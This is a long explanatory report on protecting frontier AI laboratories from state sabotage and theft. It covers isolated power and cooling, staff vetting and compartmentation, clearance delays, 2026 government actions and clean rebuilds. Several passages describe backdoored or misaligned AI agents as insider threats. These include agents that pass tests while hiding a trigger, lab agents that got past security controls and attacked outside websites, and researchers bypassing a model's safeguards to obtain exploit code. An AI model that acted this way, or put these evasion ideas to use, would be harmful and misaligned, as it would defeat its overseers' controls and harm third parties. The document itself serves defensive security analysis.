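A laboratory can put the controls for power and cooling on their own network, isolated from the internet and the research machines. Maintenance companies would still want temperature readings and fault reports, and a data diode could send these out without letting commands in. The laboratory also needs mechanical cut-offs that software cannot override, and staff who can run the plant by hand. If they have recently done so with the control system switched off, that is good evidence that they can.

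On-site power protects a cluster from a grid failure, but the generators' controllers and service contracts also need protection, and gas turbines depend on a pipeline. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines supply-chain weaknesses in equipment for on-site, off-grid and grid power. Keeping both sources is safer than relying on one. If an attack had a 10 per cent chance of disabling each, and the two were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 per cent. If both used the same controller or maintenance company, that chance could be close to 10 per cent.

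Spare parts, by contrast, shorten the delay after a successful attack. The table below applies the earlier formula, with the same illustrative probabilities, to an attack that destroys a critical power component. Replacement takes six months without a spare and is assumed to take half a month with one.

| Protection | Chance of access | Chance of effect given access | Months lost | Chance of success | Expected delay |
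|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected controls, no spare | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 30% | 1.8 months |
| Connected controls, spare on site | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.15 months |
| Separate controls, no spare | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6 | 3% | 0.18 months |
| Separate controls, spare on site | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.015 months |

Spares and separate controls reduce the expected delay by about the same amount in this example, but they affect an attacker's decision differently. With separate controls and no spare, the attacker still has a 3 per cent chance of causing a six-month delay, odds that a desperate government might accept. A spare on site limits the delay from a successful attack to two weeks. Spares are also one of the few defences that work even if nobody detects the intruder.

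An identical spare transformer connected to the same compromised controls could fail in the same way as the original, so staff have to find the cause before they install the spare, which should stay disconnected until then. Large transformers are expensive and scarce, and a laboratory that hoards them will delay other construction projects, possibly including its own next site.

The most complete protection is a second data centre with its own power supply and a recent copy of the model, which staff would deliver on encrypted disks. The second site needs the same security as the first. Harris and Harris point out that without a second site, a laboratory whose secure site fails must either stop work or move its model somewhere less secure. An attacker who wanted to steal the model might cause an outage to prompt such a move.

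## Vetting and separating the staff

An isolated project still needs people to carry in data, code and equipment, so an attacker who cannot get in over the network has more reason to work through the staff. The workers who may have carried Stuxnet into Natanz probably did so unknowingly. Other workers might knowingly help an attacker because a rival had recruited, threatened or planted them. Vetting lowers the attacker's chance of gaining access through the staff, while dividing up what the staff know and can do lowers the chance that such access has any effect.

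Attackers can also steal research through the staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain research know-how, and the experts they consulted rated the human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest state agencies. Some of these routes, such as careless talk at a conference, don't require disloyalty.

### The five staff levels in the SL5 draft

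Thiergart and colleagues want a laboratory to rate every job's sensitivity from 1 to 5, based on how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. Level 1 is ordinary corporate access, and level 5 is for custodians of the model weights. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The draft leaves the full definitions of the levels to a separate document but describes how the requirements increase from one level to the next.

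| Staff level | Checks before access | Monitoring | Main obligations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | Deeper checks | More frequent or detailed | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and with referees | More frequent or detailed | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
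| 5 | Interviews with the person and with referees | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The rule on entering protected areas could make level 5 a large group. Everyone on the isolated network works in a Red Zone, which only level 5 staff may enter unescorted, so even a level 4 researcher needs a level 5 colleague alongside at all times. A laboratory with 500 researchers on the network would therefore have to put most of them through the strictest vetting or employ many escorts.

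Two-person rules are meant to contain whoever gets past the vetting. Two people must be present in a Red Zone, and any operation on the weights needs two approvals, one from a level 5 custodian. The laboratory can enforce the approval rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. If one employee in 1,000 secretly worked for a rival and the laboratory paired people at random, the chance that both members of a pair were disloyal would be about one in a million. Two agents who knew of each other would try to work the same shift, so the American guidance behind the draft suggests rotating the pairs.

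The two-person rule works best against an obvious act, such as plugging in an unauthorised disk. It is weaker against hidden corruption, because the second person sees only a plausible change to training code and may approve it in good faith. To catch it, the second person has to understand the work well enough to notice what is wrong.

Rescreening takes place every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and sooner if monitoring turns up something worrying. The American guidance says that disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues often precede some insider crimes, so the security team is supposed to work with the personnel department. Former employees are harder to control. The draft mentions restrictions after employment only for level 5, although researchers at lower levels may know just as much about how the next model will work. Many American laboratories are in California,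 where courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements.

### Whether private vetting can be enough

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest imitation of government clearance that is feasible for a private company, but accept that it may not be enough without government help. A company can check public records and phone referees, but it has no access to intelligence files, which might show, for example, that an applicant's old classmate now works for a foreign security service.

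Employment law limits private vetting further. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California employer who commissions an investigative report must disclose its nature and scope, get the person's written consent and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, since nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a laboratory in California or Illinois could carry out all the monitoring they want.

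A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation about access. Nevo thinks screening may need exceptions in employment law and cites the American nuclear regulator as a precedent. Either arrangement would give the laboratories some of the state's powers, and they probably need at least that much to defend against a level 5 attacker.

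### How long clearance takes and who could get it

Government clearance is slow. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people who hold clearances, reports these average times in days for employees of American defence contractors in the third quarter of fiscal 2026:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

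A Top Secret clearance takes eight months, which is longer than the estimated American lead over China. Thiergart and colleagues want a laboratory to be able to switch to SL5 within six months. To meet that target, a laboratory that relied on government clearance would have to start vetting before it decided to switch.

Older figures for clearance times look shorter because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. With those cases excluded, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret among contractors, while the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* showed 205 and 92 days across the whole government. The slowest tenth probably includes many people who have relatives abroad or have lived abroad for long periods, as is true of much of the AI workforce.

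GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance kept rising from fiscal 2022 to 2025. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites GAO's figure of 206 days for the fastest 90 per cent in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The investigation stage has since fallen from 157 days to 60 for Top Secret cases, again excluding the slowest tenth, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that, according to an official at the agency that runs most of these investigations, it now uses AI for many small decisions that are then passed up to a person. But deciding a case now takes longer than investigating it, so faster investigations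 alone would leave most of the wait.

A project in a hurry can let people start work before their checks are complete. About 80 per cent of workers undergoing federal vetting start this way, although that figure is based on incomplete data from the agencies. The SL5 draft also permits provisional access, with extra safeguards. Such access risks becoming permanent. Homeland Security Newswire relays a report that one aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal vetting process.

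Eligibility for a security clearance could be a bigger obstacle than the time it takes to get one. Just Security reports an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. An American clearance normally requires citizenship, and nobody has published how many of these researchers have become citizens. In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers with the same proportion, 700 would have foreign backgrounds. If half of them and all of the other 300 were citizens, 650 researchers could apply for clearance. The remaining 350 would have to leave the protected work or be vetted in some other way.

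The government could probably handle the extra vetting cases. Its main investigating agency had about 152,000 cases pending in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, so another 1,000 would add less than 1 per cent. With political backing, a laboratory's cases might also go to the front of the queue. But neither capacity nor priority would help an employee who is ineligible, or one whose family history takes a long time to check in a country that will not cooperate.

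Excluding all foreigners would deprive an American project of many of its best people. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Officials have considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, and in June 2026 a short-lived export order cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two of them. Just Security favours judging people by their contacts and conduct instead, as American arms-export rules already allow in some cases. The criteria in those rules are regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. This would let a laboratory keep more of its staff, but the laboratory would have to find out about the contacts.

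### China's limits on travel

China has tried to keep its AI researchers away from foreign governments. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. Soon afterwards The Information reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was holding some employees' passports, so they could no longer travel abroad freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and described instructions from officials or employers, not a published law.

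The authorities reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018, and she spent almost three years there before returning home. Keeping people in the country also makes it harder for foreign companies to hire them or for foreign intelligence agencies to recruit them in person.

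These limits do more to protect know-how than to prevent sabotage. A saboteur inside a Chinese laboratory would never need to leave the country, and a foreign agency could still approach staff online or through a relative abroad. American projects might adopt similar rules, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication in their top two levels of protection.

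China can use the state's investigative powers directly, and it needs foreign researchers less than the United States does. But according to Just Security, Beijing recruits top AI researchers from abroad, including some with no previous ties to China. Each hire gives a rival intelligence agency a chance to place an agent.

### Compartmentation and the Manhattan Project

Compartmentation means giving workers only the information their jobs require. An AI laboratory might separate the people who choose the training data from those who design the model, and both from those who run the cluster. An employee recruited by an adversary could then betray only one part of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle for protecting know-how, and their framework applies it more strictly at each higher level.

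The usual model for a national AI project is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how common the comparison has become. A congressional commission recommended a similar programme for advanced AI in 2024, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025.

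General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, regarded compartmentation as the heart of its security. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. He thought this also made them more efficient by keeping scientists from working on other people's problems. The rule suited much of the project, because most of its workers, who numbered more than 100,000 at the peak, could build a plant or watch a dial without knowing that the product was a bomb.

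The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort, complained that compartmentation had delayed it by many months by keeping apart scientists who needed each other's results. His estimate can't be checked, and he was not a neutral witness, since Groves distrusted him and had him followed. But Richard Feynman, who supervised a group doing calculations at Los Alamos, described the same problem on a smaller scale. He recalled that the young soldiers in the group solved three problems in nine months while they did not know what the numbers were for, and nine in three months after he got permission to tell them. Some of that ninefold increase in speed came from better ways of organising the work, but by Feynman's account the soldiers invented several of these themselves once they understood the purpose.

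Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its vetting. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. Theodore Hall, a physicist recruited from Harvard at 18, decided on his own to pass secrets to Moscow. George Koval, an American trained by Soviet military intelligence, was drafted into the US Army, which assigned him to the project's plants. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design that Fuchs and Hall had described.

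Fuchs and Hall worked at Los Alamos, where compartmentation was weakest. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that the scientists there be free to discuss the whole problem with each other, and Groves reluctantly agreed. The case therefore shows that the project's leaders thought strict compartmentation would hinder the hardest research too much, not that it fails against spies. An AI laboratory would probably face the same choice over its core researchers, who also know the most secrets.

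The comparison with AI has several weaknesses. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories. An AI developer buys its chips and employs far fewer people, a much larger share of whom do research. It therefore has fewer people to vet, but also fewer jobs that someone can do without understanding them. Los Alamos was a closed wartime site where the army read the mail, and few AI researchers would accept such conditions in peacetime. Stolen knowledge may also be useful sooner today. The Soviet Union had to obtain uranium and build reactors before it could use what its spies had learned, while a state that already has large clusters could try out a stolen training method within days.

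The spies are only known to have stolen secrets. Their success is good evidence that a determined state can place people inside a secret national project, but it is little help in judging whether those people could have stopped the project. Compartmentation could hinder a saboteur or help one. An employee who sees only one part of the work will find it harder to design a change that ruins months of training without being noticed, but colleagues who also see only their own parts are less likely to notice that the pieces no longer fit together.

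### What vetting misses

Vetting mainly examines a person's past, but the threat may come later. A researcher with no suspicious contacts can acquire a gambling debt, or receive a message from security officers who are visiting her parents. Nevo lists bribery and extortion among the routes into a laboratory, and suggests that staff who could undermine security on their own may eventually need special protection. He also wants clear procedures for employees to tell the government about threats. These procedures will work only if employees can report threats without losing their jobs.

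Loyalties can also change after someone has passed every check. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. He then passed two lie-detector tests before his arrest in 1994. His case suggests that government vetting may not solve the problem that private vetting leaves unsolved.

The US government now tries to catch such changes through continuous vetting, which automatically checks official records and sends an alert when something new appears. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of fiscal 2026. An alert offers little protection until someone investigates it. The records mostly show events such as arrests and debts, so they may contain nothing about a person who has secretly changed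 sides.

Contractors are another gap. The people who repair the cooling plant or replace a faulty switch may visit many sites and work for companies several steps down the supply chain. The SL5 draft requires an escort with level 5 clearance for any contractor who lacks it, and assigns sensitivity levels to developers at outside suppliers. But an escort who knows about AI and nothing about pumps cannot tell a proper repair from sabotage. Vetting also doesn't stop a loyal employee from bringing in an infected disk by mistake. Preventing that requires controls on disks and a separate check of every delivery.

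### Replacing staff with AI agents

Laboratories increasingly use AI agents for work that researchers and engineers used to do, which could greatly reduce the number of people with access. If each person in a group is equally and independently likely to work for a rival, the chance that at least one does is given by the same formula as the chance of finding an altered chip in a sample. The table applies this formula to illustrative figures, with much better vetting in the last column.

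| People with access | If one in 1,000 is disloyal | If one in 2,000 is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |

On these assumptions, cutting the number of people from 1,000 to 100 reduces the risk far more than making the vetting twice as good. A smaller group is also quicker to clear and easier to protect from threats. But each remaining person may control more of the work, which would make them a more valuable target.

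The agents themselves then need checking. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff. It uses an American government definition under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so the argument applies whether or not a model has intentions. An agent might cause harm because its training went wrong, an attacker poisoned its training data, or it followed an instruction hidden in a document. Apollo Research adds that AI models have recently gained much more access to classified data and restricted networks.

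Some controls for people also apply to AI agents. A laboratory can limit what each agent may read and change, log everything it does and suspend it immediately. It can also test an agent thousands of times before giving it access, which it cannot do with a job applicant. However, an agent with a backdoor that responds only to an obscure trigger could pass all those tests.

The two-person rule works poorly for AI models. Two people are unlikely to share the same secret loyalty, but two copies of a model share the same weights and therefore any backdoor in them, so one copy cannot independently check the other's work. Using a different model as the second reviewer would help if the two had not been trained on the same poisoned text. For the most important operations, a laboratory would still want a person to approve the change. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models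 as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for them.

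## Judging how hardened projects are now and how soon they could be

Most of the protection described so far is only planned. Current best practice at frontier laboratories does not reach SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an overview by the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the SL5 draft. The group thinks that, on the default path, laboratories will probably automate their own AI research before they reach SL5. There is too little public evidence to assign a level to Chinese developers.

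### What American laboratories disclose

Laboratories publish more about which attackers they aim to withstand than about how well they could withstand them. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard called ASL-3, meant to keep criminals and most other non-state attackers from stealing its model weights. The company's policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A state trying to stop a rival's project could run such a programme and recruit such insiders. Anthropic may have added considerable protection since then, but outsiders can't tell how much.

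Accidents provide some independent evidence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported models that got past security controls over the summer and attacked other organisations' websites. Submitting a visa application online requires internet access, so those test systems were not air-gapped. The SL5 draft would confine such experiments to the isolated network. The incidents are a poor guide to how the companies store their weights, which may be much better protected than the test systems.

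Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Investigators found it plugged into a USB port behind a television. The complaint alleges that staff used the room to discuss unpublished research and dealings with the government. The charge is unproven, and the White House's AI chief, Jay Clayton, did not say that a state was involved. If the charge is true, an employee was able to get a recording device into one of the company's most sensitive rooms.

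None of the leading American laboratories has made public the facts that matter most for sabotage, such as how many copies of the weights exist, how soon the company could resume training after losing a site, or whether it has ever found a state intruder in its research network. Companies have good reasons to keep these facts secret, so withholding them is not a sign of weak security.

### What Washington has required

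No published federal rule requires these companies to harden their research systems against a capable state. At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still arguing in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government should treat laboratory security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

The main American measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's military, intelligence and civilian systems. It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA)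 decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access to these models, but it does not require laboratories to address either on their own networks.

The framework may go further, with security conditions that only the companies and the government have seen. The White House finalised it in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had access to it, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

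Official guidance on securing AI data centres is at an early stage. NIST published a draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July and took comments until 25 September. It compares the hardware, software, working practices and storage of AI data centres with those of older supercomputing centres to find threats that existing guidance misses. The draft is useful groundwork for a later standard, but a laboratory could not use it to show that it would withstand an attack by a state. For levels below SL5, the benchmarks in RAND's 2024 study are still a practical starting point, though they are only recommendations and nobody certifies laboratories against them.

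National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes a second official document, which sets out ten voluntary practices for laboratories training or testing AI agents that misbehave. NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 16 October. Laboratories should limit each agent's permissions, watch for attempts to copy model weights, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. Such a gateway gives a laboratory more control than an open network would, but it does not air-gap the laboratory's systems.

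The ten practices concern actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. If an outsider plants a backdoor in the model or hides an instruction in a document, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. Sabotage through a poisoned model therefore mostly falls under ordinary cybersecurity rules rather than the new definition.

Stricter requirements may follow. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk reports that the force is considering compulsory incident reports, and one of its committees covers protecting critical infrastructure. Compulsory reports would at least give officials some of the information the public lacks.

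### The June 2026 access order

The American government has intervened most forcefully over who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

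The order came as a private letter from the Commerce Department under export control law. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, explain that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use the models. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites an Axios report that the licence requirement also covered "domestic transfer". American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States much like sending it abroad. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

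Anthropic turned both models off for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day, about two and a half weeks after the shutdown.

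The dispute was about misuse of the models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important models, faster warnings about misuse, joint research and work on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation. Nothing it announced required it to isolate a network or change how it vets staff.

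The episode shows that Washington can take control of access to a private model overnight, without owning the company. It also affected other developers, including OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. But the legal reach of this power is uncertain. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all.

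Officials have so far not imposed a general rule on foreign staff. A source told Gold that people working on the June executive order had floated a ban on foreign nationals working on such models, but that it never reached a draft. The United States is far from having a nationalised project, and further from having a hardened one. Its laboratories are private and testing is largely voluntary, though the government is willing to use compulsion when a model alarms it.

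### What is known about Chinese projects

China's best-known AI developers are also companies. 80,000 Hours lists large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they probably have less of their own money for secure buildings and large security teams, though state funding could make up the difference.

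The Chinese government is starting to treat the strongest models as assets to protect. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft might also restrict the use abroad of language models that officials judge "world-leading". Alibaba, meanwhile, released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

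If other Chinese developers follow Alibaba, they will have the same reason as American laboratories to build enclaves around their weights. Those enclaves would also make some kinds of sabotage harder. But an export ban alone does not secure a laboratory, because it only controls what leaves the country.

Three unknowns about China could each change the assessment. The public has no reliable account of security inside China's leading laboratories. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether it has prepared isolated sites that the companies could move into. The government might also be running a separate secret project. A frontier-scale project would compete with the companies for scarce chips and well-known researchers, so foreign intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing it, although the public might not.

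### The AI 2027 forecast so far

The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how China might centralise and isolate its AI research. In the scenario, one developer, "DeepCent", leads the work after a merger in mid-2026. The government sets up a protected zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing for researchers, and sends more than 80 per cent of its new chips there.

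In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model in February 2027, and the American president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, a fictional Chinese AI company. By then 40 per cent of China's computing power for AI is in a central development zone, which China has air-gapped and divided internally, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. American sabotage succeeds by December, so in the scenario isolation works at first but loses some of its value within a year.

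| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: the leading American laboratory is at about SL2 and working towards SL3 | No independent public rating, but best practice is below SL5 |
| Mid-2026: China pools its leading companies' research | The known developers are still separate companies |
| Mid-2026: most new Chinese chips go to one protected zone | Unknown |
| Early 2027: Chinese researchers work in an isolated zone | Not yet due |
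| Late 2027: Chinese weights have the highest level of security | Not yet due |

The forecast was right that both governments would take a closer interest in frontier models and that American laboratories would remain well short of SL5. The merger of Chinese companies it predicted appears to be late. A delay of a few months would not refute the rest of the forecast, since China could pool its companies at any time. But given the delay, it would be a mistake to assume that a sealed Chinese project already exists, or to use the scenario as evidence of how one would perform.

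### The SL5 timetable

In the scenario, China gets from its merger to the highest level of weight security in about 18 months. The real American effort is slower. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A laboratory would prepare the slow and expensive parts in advance while working normally. Switching to SL5 would then take six months according to the draft, or three to six months according to the task force's own page.

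The switch can be short only if the preparation is already done. Thiergart and colleagues limit their first draft to requirements with long lead times, because a laboratory cannot add these quickly once the need becomes urgent. They name building facilities, procuring hardware and developing organisational capability.

A laboratory has to decide what its buildings should protect against before it designs them. The draft takes its construction rules from the American standard for rooms that hold classified information. Thiergart and colleagues explain that which of those rules a laboratory needs depends on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms. A company that builds only to protect weights and keys could find a few years later that its site is unsuitable for the broader goal. The draft also warns that SL5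 may need an updated version of the standard with additions for AI data centres, so anyone who starts building now is working to an unfinished specification.

Chips take even longer, because manufacturers decide on security features years before a chip is available. A discovery announced in December 2026 complicates the choice of hardware. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) summarises a joint statement by American agencies, which confirmed that AI developers had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they wanted faster upgrades.

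An SL5 site relies on cryptography to encrypt its links and check the signatures on its code and firmware. The draft's pair of encryptors from different makers protects against a fault in one device, but protects much less if both use the same flawed algorithm. A laboratory buying hardware for 2029 therefore needs equipment whose algorithms it can replace, and a safe way to bring the replacements into an isolated network.

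Staffing is the easiest part of air-gapping to overlook. Vetting has to begin well before the switch, and cleared staff still have to learn to work without outside software libraries, online help or remote access. A laboratory can rehearse this by disconnecting one team for a month and recording what stops working.

The first three tasks in the table below run in parallel, and the switch starts when all of them are complete, so the longest one determines the date. Only the staffing time is based on reported averages; the other times are assumptions.

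| Task | Starting from nothing | Left after two years of preparation | Left after three years of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with the required features | 36 months | 12 months | 0 |
| Shielded building | 24 months | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted staff | 8 months | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to the isolated network | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total time after the decision | 42 months | 18 months | 6 months |

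On these figures, an unprepared laboratory that decided in January 2027 would finish in July 2030. Two years of preparation would more than halve the wait, but the laboratory would still miss the six-month target by a year because of the chips. Spending more on buildings or guards would not bring the date forward. The laboratory could isolate sooner with ordinary chips, but its protection would be weaker than SL5.

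AI laboratories may need SL5 before they reach it. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #193* quoted a new warning in Anthropic's share-offering document that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning describes a possibility, and companies have legal reasons to list risks broadly. But if a laboratory automated most of its research in 2027 and reached SL5 in 2029, it would be an especially attractive target with incomplete defences for two years.

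### Pre-positioned access

A state that expects a rival to isolate its project can try to pre-position access to the project's systems before that happens. If the project then disconnects without finding the foothold, the foothold remains inside the air-gapped network.

In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had gained this kind of access to the computer networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and that the group wanted to be able to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war. China denies responsibility.

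One of the victims was a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The security company Dragos found that the group had been in its network for more than 300 days. The utility learned of the intrusion when the FBI called in late 2023. Larger organisations have better security teams, but a data centre may depend on a utility like this one.

The Volt Typhoon case is evidence that a capable state will spend years holding access it does not yet use, and that the victim may not notice. Nobody has publicly shown that Volt Typhoon got into an AI laboratory. The case is still a reason to examine energy and water systems, which will remain connected after the laboratory disconnects.

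The United States has probably done similar things in China. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips. That access may have ended long ago, but a Chinese security officer would still have to consider whether any of it survived in the company's design systems.

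Disconnection hinders an intruder who depends on a live connection. Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' machines, which left little malicious software to find. An operator working this way from abroad would lose control as soon as the laboratory disconnected its network. Anything that works without a remote operator could remain, such as altered firmware, a program set to run on a certain date, or a password that an insider could use.

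A foothold also loses value as the laboratory changes. AI developers often replace their chips and rewrite their code, and an attacker who cannot see inside cannot update their malware to match. Malware written for a 2026 cluster might do nothing on a 2028 one. Footholds in things that change more slowly, such as a building's control systems, a supplier's firmware or an old software library, will last longer.

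Isolating a network can make it harder to find malware already inside, because defenders can no longer detect it by its traffic to its operators and it may stay dormant until it acts. A laboratory should therefore search thoroughly before it disconnects and keep its network records for later study.

### What a clean rebuild requires

Instead of searching the old system, a laboratory can build a new one beside it and carry across as little as possible. The laboratory treats everything on the old network as suspect, including the tools it would normally use to check that network. Staff then have to justify each item they move to the new network.

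Wiping a machine's disk does not remove corrupted firmware, which sits below the operating system and survives a normal reinstallation. Because corrupted firmware could falsely report that an update succeeded, the laboratory would have to rewrite it with equipment connected directly to the chip, or buy new machines through a channel the attacker could not have predicted. The same applies to the firmware in each server's small management controllers.

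A compiler is a program that turns the source code programmers write into instructions for the machine. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it produces, including new copies of itself, while the source code looks clean. Software rebuilt from reviewed source code is therefore only as trustworthy as the compiler. One remedy is to compile the same code through a second, independent compiler and compare the results.

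AI may make it practical to replace old code instead of reviewing it all. According to thezvi, the network equipment company Cisco plans to have a team of two rewrite 98 per cent of its legacy code within two years. The team's leader had only four weeks to show that this could work, so it is still a goal. A laboratory that used this approach would also have to trust the model that wrote the new code.

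Every password and cryptographic key has to be new as well. If an intruder copied a signing key, the laboratory can't trust any signature made with it after the theft, and may not know when the theft happened. Staff should create the new keys on machines that were never part of the old network.

A partial rebuild can leave considerable risk. Suppose an attacker has five independent footholds, and the rebuild has a 90 per cent chance of removing each one. The chance that at least one survives is:

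1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

If the chance of removing each foothold rises to 99 per cent, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. The footholds may not be independent, since finding one can lead to the others. But the example shows why removing only the malware that has been found is a poor substitute for a rebuild.

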